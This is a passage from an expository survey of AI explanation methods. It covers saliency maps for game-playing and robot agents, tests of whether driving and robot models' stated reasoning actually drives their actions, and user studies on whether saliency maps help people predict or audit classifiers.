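|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| Blurring (2018 method) | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

No method did well throughout. Occlusion was best for the estimate and SARFA for the advantage, but only when the test started from a black screen. When it started from random noise, both did worse than a random map. Occlusion with gray squares did well from noise but poorly from black. The scores also varied a lot between frames, so small differences in the table mean little.

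None of the SARFA maps the researchers inspected highlighted the displayed score, while maps from every other method regularly did. The score is a good clue to how the game is going, so a map may highlight it because it affects the agent's estimate of value rather than its next move. In Amidar, though, altering the score changed how the agent played.

### Attention built into the agent, and maps as a debugging tool

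*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) builds the map into the agent by adding a small module after the convolutional layers. The module computes a weight for each position and multiplies the features there by it before passing them on. The weights then serve as a saliency map without further computation. A weight near zero shows that little information from that position's features reached the later layers. A high weight is harder to interpret, since those layers may still ignore the features. The map is also the same for every action.

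One version of the agent produced a saliency map with little or no loss in score, but the map was coarse. This version averaged 624 points in Breakout and 6,634 in BeamRider, compared with 618 and 6,949 for the same network without the module. A second version, redesigned to give sharp maps, scored 532 in Breakout and 866 in BeamRider. Part of the drop came from summing the features over all positions, which discards information about where things are. The researchers needed this step to fit the network into memory.

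They also compared the maps with recordings of where human players looked, which tests only whether the maps are plausible. No version consistently matched the human recordings best, and the sharp version's average agreement with them was worse than chance in two of five games.

A built-in map has to be interpreted too. When the coarse map stayed bright over the upper part of the Breakout wall, Nikulin and colleagues speculated that the agent had no concept of a tunnel and kept hitting the place where it had already broken bricks. This explanation is almost the opposite of the 2018 one, and they didn't test it either. Atrey and colleagues included it among the 46 claims in their survey.

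In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) asked whether methods designed for classifiers would work on agents playing Breakout and Seaquest. Plain gradients were too noisy, and Grad-CAM's maps had no visible relationship to the action the agent took. Guided backpropagation gave the clearest and steadiest maps. It has been criticized as little more than an edge detector, but the researchers concluded that this criticism doesn't apply to agents.

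Their evidence doesn't establish that, because the researchers judged the maps by eye and didn't repeat the randomization test. But they did use the maps to find real errors. One agent was scoring over 3,000 points in Seaquest, so nothing seemed wrong. Its maps looked sensible for the part of the network that compares actions but chaotic for the part that estimates value. The researchers then found two layers joined incorrectly in the value part. Maps can help find such errors even if they don't explain any particular move.

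An agent can respond to an object without having learned what to do about it. Another Seaquest agent's value map highlighted the oxygen bar when the submarine was running out of air, but the agent had never learned to surface.

### Tracking attention through training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned saliency maps into numbers that they could compare between agents and test against behavior. They added up the scores of the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged over a fixed set of 50 inputs. In its simplest form, the attention to object $o$ is

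$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\sum_{p \in o} S_p(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs and $S_p(x)$ is pixel $p$'s score. They call this attention, although it comes from saliency maps (mainly LRP) and not from attention layers. Because the inputs stay the same throughout training, any change in $h$ must come from the network's weights. An edge detector would give a flat line.

In Breakout, they followed ten agents trained with each of four algorithms. At first, all the agents' attention moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle, before their play had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of attention rose again to about 60% for DQN and a variant called QR-DQN, but stayed at about 20% for A2C and PPO, even though the QR-DQN agents earned similar scores to the A2C and PPO agents.

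This suggests that the DQN and QR-DQN agents depend more on the bricks than the A2C and PPO agents do. To test this, the researchers changed the bricks' color. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at times during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recoloring the score and the top wall, which changed a similar number of pixels, affected none of the agents.

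The replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN train on repeatedly, may be one reason for the difference. DQN agents with small buffers had attention to the bricks closer to that of A2C and PPO agents, and new colors harmed their performance less. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and this experiment used only three agents per setting.

In a second experiment, the researchers added another ball to Pong. When the extra ball earned no reward, agents still gave it some attention, and in a separate test they pursued it in some trials. When hitting it earned points, agents focused mainly on it and usually chose it over the original ball. Swapping the balls' colors made no difference.

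In the third experiment, a simulated human arm had to press the correct one of four buttons. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision. Agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons significantly more attention, which suggests that the first group had memorized where to reach. But the agents with moving buttons also performed far worse (an average score of −4.5, compared with 76.4), so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The increase in attention also wasn't statistically conclusive when measured with gradients instead of LRP.

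For the Atari games, the main patterns held across four saliency methods, but the amounts differed. In the custom Pong games, three of the methods gave over 60% of the total saliency to the background. Doubling the ball's size raised its share even before training, so $h$ partly reflects object size. The method also requires someone to define the objects in advance, and it can't easily represent relationships between them, such as distance. It is therefore better suited to comparing agents on the same images than to measuring how much one object matters.

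### Hiding what a robot relies on while it works

Researchers now apply similar tests to vision-language-action models. *VLA-Trace* (2026) found that when models had to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, their attention moved from the stove to the pot as the task progressed. *ActGaze* (2026) returns to built-in attention. It adds a component that predicts which image patches matter for the next movement and uses the prediction to guide the robot.

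In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) tested their saliency maps during whole tasks. Their robot model starts with random movements and refines them over 32 steps, using the images and instructions at each step. To make a map, they combined the model's attention weights with gradients and averaged over the steps. In simulation, they hid the top-ranked image patches, let the robot act on what remained, and ranked the patches again each time the robot received new images. The table gives the share of tasks the robot completed. AGVP is a method that uses attention weights alone.

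| Test | Random patches | AGVP | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% hidden (lower is better) | 65.8% | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Meta-World, only top 30% visible (higher is better) | 12.6% | 22.8% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO, top 10% hidden (lower is better) | 84.5% | 41.5% | 59.5% |
| LIBERO, only top 30% visible (higher is better) | 4.8% | 56.0% | 37.0% |

Both methods clearly found patches that the robot needed, but neither was best on both sets of tasks. The comparison gave GRAF-VLA an advantage, because the researchers tuned its settings on this kind of test (with different random seeds) but used AGVP's published settings.

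Judging a map by a single decision could give a different answer from judging it over whole tasks. On Meta-World, hiding AGVP's top 20% of patches changed the robot's next planned movements slightly more than hiding GRAF-VLA's (15.1 against 14.8, measured as the distance between the plans made with and without the patches hidden), but hiding GRAF-VLA's patches caused many more failures over whole tasks. A small change at the wrong moment can ruin a task, even though the robot may recover from a larger change at another time.

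Some of GRAF-VLA's maps also highlighted empty corners of the image. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the known tendency of vision transformers to store information about the whole scene in uninformative patches. If they are right, the robot does depend on those patches, but for information from elsewhere in the image.

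## Do an agent's stated reasons reflect what moved it?

A saliency map can highlight the car ahead, but it can't show whether an agent braked because the car was close or because its brake lights came on. A sentence can make that distinction, though it may be false. The first systems that wrote such sentences for agents learned to write them from people, as the bird network had.

### Reasons borrowed from human players

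The idea goes back to *Rationalization* (Harrison, Ehsan and colleagues, 2017), which proposed explaining an agent's move as if a human had made it. The test case was Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river of floating logs. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) collected explanations from 60 players by pausing the game for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it aloud. This produced over 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons. A recurrent network then learned to turn the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left into a sentence explaining the move.

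The researchers built two versions, one that received only a 7 by 7 window around the frog and one that received the whole board. The window was enough for a reinforcement learning agent to play well. For a move to the right, the window version's stated reason was the cars to the left and in front, while the whole-board version's was being more centered and having more time to react.

When people compared the two, 48 had more confidence in the agent with the whole-board sentences and 15 had more confidence in the agent with the others. But an agent that receives only the window can't react to anything outside it, so the whole-board sentences could cite things that had no influence on the move.

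Ehsan and colleagues wrote that their rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process", and accepted this in return for speed and readability. In their user studies, human players made the moves, so the rationales weren't about an agent's decisions.

### Tying the sentence to the controller's attention

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, wanted introspective explanations instead. Their controller predicts a car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam video. Like the Atari agents with built-in attention, it multiplies the features of each image region by an attention weight. A second network then writes a sentence such as "The car slows down because the light is red". It receives the controller's predicted commands, and the researchers tried three ways of choosing its image features:

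- With strong alignment, it reuses the features that the controller's attention selected.
- With weak alignment, it has its own attention weights, and training penalizes it when they differ from the controller's.
- The rationalizing version has its own weights and no penalty.

If $\alpha^c_i$ is the controller's weight for region $i$ and $\alpha^j_i$ the sentence writer's, the penalty at each moment is proportional to

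$$\sum_i \alpha^c_i \log\frac{\alpha^c_i}{\alpha^j_i}$$

Suppose the controller puts 0.9 of its attention on the car ahead and 0.1 on a road sign, while the writer puts 0.5 on each. The sum is then 0.37. It would be 0 if the writer's weights matched the controller's. In one example, the controller attended to a slow car in front, and the aligned versions produced explanations that mentioned that car. The rationalizing version produced the explanation that the car was turning right.

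Judges rated the explanations for 250 video clips. They found 66.0% correct with weak alignment and 64.0% correct for the rationalizing version. Strong alignment, which ties explanations most closely to the controller, scored lowest at 62.4%. Each version differs from the next by only four or five clips, and the ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The training sentences came from people who watched human drivers and imagined themselves as driving instructors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can obtain the controller's actual reasons, and that a highly weighted region may have no causal effect on the driving. Alignment also links the sentence to the controller only by location, so if the region contains a stopped car under a red light, the sentence can mention the light even though the controller responded to the car.

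### Reasoning that comes before the action

Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) now write their reasoning first and then compute the action from the images and that text. Unlike the Frogger sentences, this reasoning can therefore influence the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls such reasoning functional if it improves the action, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at the action. Training a model to write reasoning might improve its driving even if the model ignores the particular words it writes.

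Their definition of faithfulness is a test by intervention. In their driving model, the reasoning consists of a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a maneuver $z_3$, such as "lane keeping". The model then outputs a trajectory $a$, a series of points the car should pass through. If someone overwrites the maneuver with $z_3'$, a faithful model must satisfy

$$p\big(a \mid do(z_3 = z_3'),\, o,\, z_1,\, z_2\big) = p(a \mid z_3')$$

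where $o$ is the camera image and $do$ marks the overwriting. Changing "lane keeping" to "turn right" must produce a right turn, even if the image alone would have led the model to stay in its lane. For an earlier part of the reasoning, the model has to write the later parts anew before it computes the trajectory.

Taken literally, the equation is too strict because its right-hand side omits the image. The words "turn right" don't specify how sharply the road bends, so a driver needs the image too. A more practical requirement is that the car turn right on whatever road the camera shows.

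### Overwriting a robot's reasoning

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) overwrote the reasoning of a robot model, DeepThinkVLA. They used ten simulated tabletop tasks that all start from the same scene, so only the words determine what the robot should do. A program replaced object names consistently, turning "turn on the stove" into "turn on the cream cheese box".

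When the instruction was wrong and the model reasoned from it, the robot usually failed. The researchers then kept the wrong instruction but replaced the reasoning with what the model had written for the correct instruction. The success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks, but remained 38.0 points below the rate when both the instruction and the reasoning were intact. When the instruction was correct but the reasoning was altered, the success rate fell by 20.8 points. In one run, the robot lifted the cream cheese instead of turning on the stove.

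The action therefore depends partly on the reasoning. Trinh and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks where language alone sets the goal. They also cite an earlier experiment by Zawalski and colleagues, in which rewriting a robot's reasoning according to human feedback raised its success rate on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, corrected other parts of DeepThinkVLA's reasoning and got a different result. They trained a separate model to estimate, from the images and the words so far, how likely the finished reasoning was to be correct. When the estimate is low, the system shifts the choice of the next word toward options that raise it. This increased the share of correct claims about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate over 1,509 simulated episodes hardly changed.

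These results are compatible because a robot's reasoning can be faithful about which object it is after but unfaithful about the state of its grasp. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, the inserted reasoning was the only input that named the right object. The camera images often show whether the gripper holds anything, so the robot may not need the sentence about its grasp.

The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to changes in its reasoning. In one scene, it approached a left turn with a yellow arrow, but its reasoning cited the green light for traffic going straight. When the researchers substituted reasoning about the arrow, the car slowed toward a stop, and the error of the best of six sampled trajectories fell from 8.83 to 2.02 meters. Automatic steering raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, collisions fell by 30.4%.

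The researchers chose those 300 drives because the original model had strayed far from the recorded route, so a second attempt could have done somewhat better by chance. But the method also did better on the same drives than choosing the best of four samples of unaltered reasoning, so the corrected words probably did improve the driving.

### Better trajectories without better reasoning

Developers usually train reasoning models for driving first on annotated examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as an accurate trajectory. Foutter and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning also improves the reasoning by comparing Alpamayo models from before and after that stage on 200 driving samples. An annotator judged whether the reasoning had changed and whether each version of it fit the scene. The researchers separately measured which trajectory was closer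 to a human driver's.

Sideways error fell most reliably when the reasoning had also improved. But trajectories often improved when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, including cases where neither the old nor the new reasoning fit the scene. The earlier model did better only when the reasoning had changed and both versions of it were wrong about the scene.

The researchers rightly call the connection inconclusive, because a model could follow its reasoning closely and still improve by learning to steer more accurately. The comparison is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably fix the reasoning, but the annotator's judgments can't show whether the trajectory depended on that reasoning.

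### Five consistency checks

Overwriting the reasoning at every training step would be impractical, so Foutter and colleagues use checks that need only the finished output:

1. Does the scene description fit the camera image?
2. Does the justification follow from the scene?
3. Does the maneuver follow from the justification?
4. Does the trajectory carry out the maneuver?
5. Does the trajectory also fit the justification directly?

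An output counts as consistent only if the answer to all five questions is yes. They argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Suppose a car stops behind another car at a red light, and the model driving it gives the light as its reason. All five answers are yes, but the model might have stopped only because of the other car, in which case it would have driven through the red light on an empty road.

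The claim that consistency is necessary also depends on the assumption that each step follows from the one before in the way a human reader would expect. A model that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes "pedestrian" and brakes for that reason fails the first check, even though it correctly states why it braked.

### Using the checks as a reward

Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model, to perform the checks. They trained it on 40,000 driving records, including some in which they had swapped parts or planted contradictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the labels, which matched the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of clear cases, depending on the check. On new records, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy was 87%.

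During reinforcement learning, the driving model received a reward for an accurate trajectory, one for the right format, and one from the critic:

$$r_{\text{faith}} = \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log P_e(\text{consistent})$$

$P_e$ is the probability that Pinocchio assigns to a pass on check $e$. Because of the logarithm, one clear failure lowers the total sharply. The logarithms for four checks at 0.95 and one at 0.01 add up to −4.8, while those for five checks at 0.6 add up to −2.6.

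The researchers trained on drives in the United States and tested on about 20,000 in Germany. Gemini judged the consistency.

| Reward during training | Trajectory error (lower is better) | Scene fits image | Trajectory fits maneuver | Trajectory fits justification | All five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.12 | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Trajectory accuracy | 4.17 | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
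| Reasoning swaps | 4.20 | 55.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Match with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Trajectory accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

The paper reports that faithfulness improved by 4% over training on the match with expert reasoning and by 18% over training on trajectory accuracy. These figures are differences in percentage points (61.4 against 57.5 and 43.4), but they measure consistency. Pinocchio had learned from Gemini's labels, so the model trained with Pinocchio had an advantage the other models lacked, because it was trained to satisfy a stand-in for Gemini, the judge that graded it.

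The row for reasoning swaps shows a limit of the consistency score. The reward favored trajectories that were more probable given the model's own reasoning than given reasoning for a different maneuver. It is the closest of the five to the definition by intervention, yet it barely raised consistency above what training on trajectory accuracy achieved. The reward may not have worked. But even if it made the trajectory depend more on the words, the consistency score couldn't reveal this, because computing it never involves changing the words.

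### Painting hazards into the scene

Foutter and colleagues did test image edits, using Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 German driving scenes. The reasoning and the output should both change in response, as in the edited-image tests of question-answering models. Gemini compared each model's outputs before and after the edit, and a response counted only if it received the top score.

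| Model | Reasoning responds | Trajectory responds | Both respond and fit each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| Trained on trajectory accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained on match with expert reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |

The paper's claim of 1.6 times the responsiveness comes from the last column, which compares 7.6% (five scenes) with 4.6% (three). A difference of two scenes is too small to show that training for consistency helps with rare hazards. The difference in the trajectory column is larger, but that column doesn't involve the reasoning. The failures are more informative. In one, after the editor added a cyclist, the model trained on trajectory accuracy produced reasoning for slowing down but a trajectory that sped up.

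### Checking the action against the plan

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with mismatches between a robot's stated plan and its movements while the robot is running, without retraining its model. The model writes a plan, such as "pick up the soup", and proposes ten sequences of movements. A simulator predicts where each would lead. A vision-language model compares each predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

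The plans rarely caused failures. On familiar tasks with the smallest training set, they were always correct, and most failures came from the robot's movements. With the check, the robot completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of learned skills, it did up to 15% better than earlier methods. With a different camera angle and background, it succeeded 45% of the time, the best result of the four methods compared.

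These experiments took place in simulation, where the system could predict outcomes with copies of the same environment. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, and that model would make mistakes. The check also can't help if none of the ten proposals carries out the plan.

Wu, Li and colleagues call a model faithful if its actions achieve what its plan describes. Such a model does what it said it would do, but it may not have reported its reasons correctly. The check does make the plan affect what the robot does. If someone changed "soup" to "butter" in the plan, the check would reject movements that pick up the soup, even if the robot model had ignored the word. But it doesn't show why the model planned to pick up the soup.

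### Finding the image regions that drive the action

*Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent's movements depend on, without considering what the agent says. It cites earlier findings that some vision-language-action models make similar movements even when all the camera images are masked. Such a model could describe the scene correctly while replaying a memorized routine.

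Their method blurs random sets of image patches and measures how far the predicted movement $a_k$ shifts from the original $a$. With $N$ random masks, the importance of patch $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{Nq}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \|a_k - a\|^2\,(1 - m_{k,i})$$

where $m_{k,i}$ is 1 if mask $k$ leaves the patch visible and 0 if it blurs it, and $q$ is the chance of blurring a patch. This is close to RISE turned around, since it averages over the masks that hide a patch instead of those that show it. Here too, an irrelevant patch doesn't score zero.

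The researchers then calculated what share of the most important patches lay in the background, away from the robot, the relevant objects and their supports. Across 41 tasks and five runs, this share correlated at −0.77 with the robot's success rate. So the robot tended to fail more often on tasks where it relied more on the background.

This doesn't show that the background caused the failures. The tasks ranged from familiar to entirely new, and an unfamiliar task could both lower success and scatter the map. The researchers also tried five cutoffs for "most important", and this figure comes from the one that gave the strongest result.

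This method's maps followed changes in behavior better than attention weights did. When the researchers altered the background, changes in the maps correlated with changes in movement at 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. However, computing one map takes about 5 seconds, while the robot model computes an action in 0.08 seconds. The method also assumes there is one right movement. If a robot could pass an obstacle equally well on either side, a tiny influence that tips the choice would look very important.

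So the plan check is useful for making a robot do what it wrote, and the masking method is useful for finding out what the robot relied on. A map could expose a false reason, for instance if the text mentions a cup but the movement depends only on the wall, but it couldn't confirm a detailed reason, such as one based on the cup's color.

### Reasoning without words

Some recent models produce no stated reasons to test. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that language is too coarse for controlling a robot, since one written step can cover many separate movements. Their model reasons in at most two lists of numbers, which it never turns into text.

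This reasoning is meant to be verifiable by another copy of the model rather than by a reader. During training, a second copy, whose weights are a running average of the first's, receives the numbers and the camera images and has to predict the correct movements from them. The reasoning counts as good if the second copy can use it to make that prediction.

It works by that standard. On a simulated benchmark that changes the objects, their positions, the wording and the task, its average success rate was 64%, compared with 58% for a strong existing model. Most of the gain came from moved objects and changed tasks. On two real robots, success on the steps of each task rose by 40.4% and 26.3%.

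The researchers compressed the numbers into plots to inspect the reasoning. In one trial, a robot was reaching for green socks on its left when someone threw them to the right. The plotted path began like the paths from trials with socks on the left and ended near the paths from trials with socks on the right. This suggests the numbers track the target, but the researchers could interpret the path only because they had comparison trials and knew where the socks were.

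A model can therefore still use reasoning to choose its actions when it no longer writes that reasoning out. Masking still works on such a model because the method needs only images and movements. Someone could also test whether the robot's actions depend on the numbers by copying them from one task into another and seeing whether the robot switches tasks. But a person could no longer read a mistaken "turn right" and correct it. Putting the numbers into words would require a translator, which could attach the wrong words to them, as can happen with a classifier's features.

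## Do these explanations help people understand or check a model?

Studies of how people use explanations measure three things that are easy to confuse, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. Some measure whether people like an explanation, as when bird watchers ranked sentences about different species. Others test whether people can predict the model's output or spot a flaw in the model, as in a study that showed students saliency maps of Atari agents. A third group measures people's decisions, such as whether to accept a classifier's label.

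### What 68 user studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. It considers only how well people performed with the maps, not how much they liked or trusted them. Of the 47 studies that compared performance with and without maps, 55% reported a benefit, 70% no effect and 30% harm. These figures overlap because one study can find a benefit in one condition and harm in another, and they don't reflect the size of the effects.

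The results depended mostly on the task. Maps often helped when people had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its output or deciding whether it was biased, and they helped mainly when the AI was wrong. Maps rarely helped when people had to judge the image, for instance by naming a bird or finding a disease, and when they did, it was mainly because the AI was right. In one study, maps improved doctors' diagnoses only when the patient had the disease, and led doctors to diagnose the disease in healthy patients.

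Müller's explanation is that a saliency map shows where the evidence is but not how the network used it. If a classifier calls a husky a wolf and the map highlights snow, the location is enough to reveal the mistake. But a person trying to name a bird looks at whatever the map highlights, which helps if the classifier found the right feature and misleads them if it didn't. Often the person doesn't need the location. In one of the reviewed studies, the maps didn't help people estimate ages from photos of faces. They presumably knew where to look for wrinkles but not how to judge age from them.

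This may also be why the choice of attribution method mattered less than Müller expected. In the study of faces, deliberately distorted maps did no more harm than normal ones, since people who don't need the location don't benefit from a more accurate one. The method mattered more when the location was essential, as when people saw only the highlighted fragments of an image and had to name the object. Maps used as feedback during training also consistently helped people learn to tell similar categories apart.

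The pattern comes from comparing studies that differed in many ways, and Müller concedes that the two kinds of task are hard to tell apart. The review also didn't exclude weak studies, and only 53% of the studies reported any statistical analysis of how people performed.

### Predicting what a network will do

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in 14 new photos. For each photo, participants could study 12 similar examples and the network's results for them. Half of the participants also saw LRP saliency maps for the examples.

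People with maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Even with maps, people correctly predicted only 43.8% of the false negatives, where the network missed an animal, and 49.2% of the false positives, where it reported one that wasn't there. The paper calls both figures well below chance, although 49.2% is about what guessing would produce. Participants expected the network to be correct in 67% of cases, but it was correct in only 43%.

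Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design can't support firm conclusions about each type of error, partly because it included no photos in which the network correctly reported no animal. That omission also makes the 60.7% score less impressive, because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photos, and someone who always predicted that it would do so would have scored 71%.

The maps did change what people paid attention to. When participants with maps listed the features they thought the network used, 84% were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% without maps. People with maps also mentioned color and background less often. A map may therefore distract people from the real cause if the network depends on contrast or lighting, which don't belong to any one place in the photo.

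Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 people and three tasks. The first was to predict a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, the classifier distinguished two plant families by their leaves, and in the third it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants studied labeled examples with or without maps, then predicted the classifier's labels for new photos. There were no maps during the test, because a map could have given the label away. The researchers measured usefulness as

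$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after studying examples with maps}}{\text{accuracy after studying examples without maps}}$$

On the husky task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps averaged 82.5% over three test sessions, while people without maps averaged 61.6%. The ratio of these scores, called utility, was 1.34. The control map highlighted whatever was visually striking in the photo, without using the classifier.

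| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |

None of the maps helped people with the fox task. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps highlighted similar-looking parts of both species, so people could see where the classifier found its evidence but not which shape or color it responded to. Their finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike supports this explanation. But the study had only three tasks, so the foxes could have been harder for some other reason.

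### Deciding whether to believe a label

People often need to know whether a particular label is right. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help with this, using 950 online participants, 50 for each combination of method and task. In one task, people saw a photo and an explanation of the classifier's prediction, without the name of the predicted class, and judged whether the prediction was correct. When shown Grad-CAM maps for bird photos, they believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the incorrect ones.

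These results show that the maps barely helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. We can't conclude that the maps made people more trusting, because no group judged the predictions without maps. In a second task, participants saw maps for four possible species and had to pick the one for the correct species. They succeeded 71% of the time when the classifier had been right but only 26% of the time when it had been wrong, about the same as guessing.

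*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE* relied on unreliable ratings, because it had people rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that it withheld information the models use. These objections mainly concern classifiers that compare parts of a photo with stored examples, rather than the Grad-CAM results.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included a group without explanations. They showed 320 people a photo, the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Other groups also saw either a map or three similar training photos from the predicted class. One of the maps came from a program that marks the most noticeable object and has no access to the classifier. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly.

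| Added to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map didn't differ significantly. On dog breeds, people shown extremal perturbations or similar photos did significantly worse than people shown no explanation. Most participants couldn't tell the breeds apart themselves, and the explanations seem to have encouraged them to accept the classifier's label.

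Two thirds of the labels in the experiment were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the photos to fool the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photos and weighted the rest to match an ordinary test set, maps looked more useful on ImageNet. People judged 84.8% of labels correctly with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with a map. But the map made without the classifier produced a similar gain, so the benefit can't have come from information about the classifier's reasons. Perhaps any map that draws attention to the main object helps people check the label.

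### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

All three comparisons found that automatic scores poorly predict which maps will help people. Nguyen and colleagues correlated how well each map located the object with how accurately people judged the label. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in the other cases. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a map located the object and how confident people were in the prediction.

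Colin and colleagues made the same comparison with the deletion score and found a weak, possibly negative relationship to utility. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people.

A developer therefore can't use a good deletion score as evidence that a map will help its users. The score may still measure faithfulness, because a faithful map can be too complicated to learn from, or can correctly mark a fox's face without showing what about the face mattered.

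### Finding a flaw that nobody mentioned

In the husky experiments, the flaw was easy to recognize once a map highlighted the snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can find a flaw they haven't been warned about. They trained classifiers to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a text tag or a blurred background. Then 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before, and some had been told about possible irrelevant cues.

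The study compared SmoothGrad with two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user names in advance, such as "tag". Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
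|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rated the flawed classifier below the midpoint. The SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating for the flawed classifier from 4 to 3 and left the sound one at 4. Müller counts this as a benefit, while Adebayo and colleagues stress that people still didn't reject the flawed classifier. Both readings fit the data, but a hospital can't rely on a neutral rating to keep a flawed classifier out of use.

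The maps also highlighted the tag when the classifier ignored it. The researchers used SSIM, the patch-by-patch measure of similarity, to compare the maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. For photos of dogs with a tag, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.76 when it ignored the tag. A bright tag in such a map therefore did not show whether the classifier used it. The maps failed to reveal reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

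*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown cues and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective.

Maps can at least suggest where to look for problems. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 classifiers to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, and found that some maps highlighted the dark corners of the picture. They suggest ignoring the prediction when this happens, but caution that a map centered on the mole doesn't prove the classifier learned something medically relevant. Given the false alarms over the tag, the warning from a highlighted corner needs checking too, for instance by cropping out the corners and rerunning the classifier.

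### When the user can't see the image

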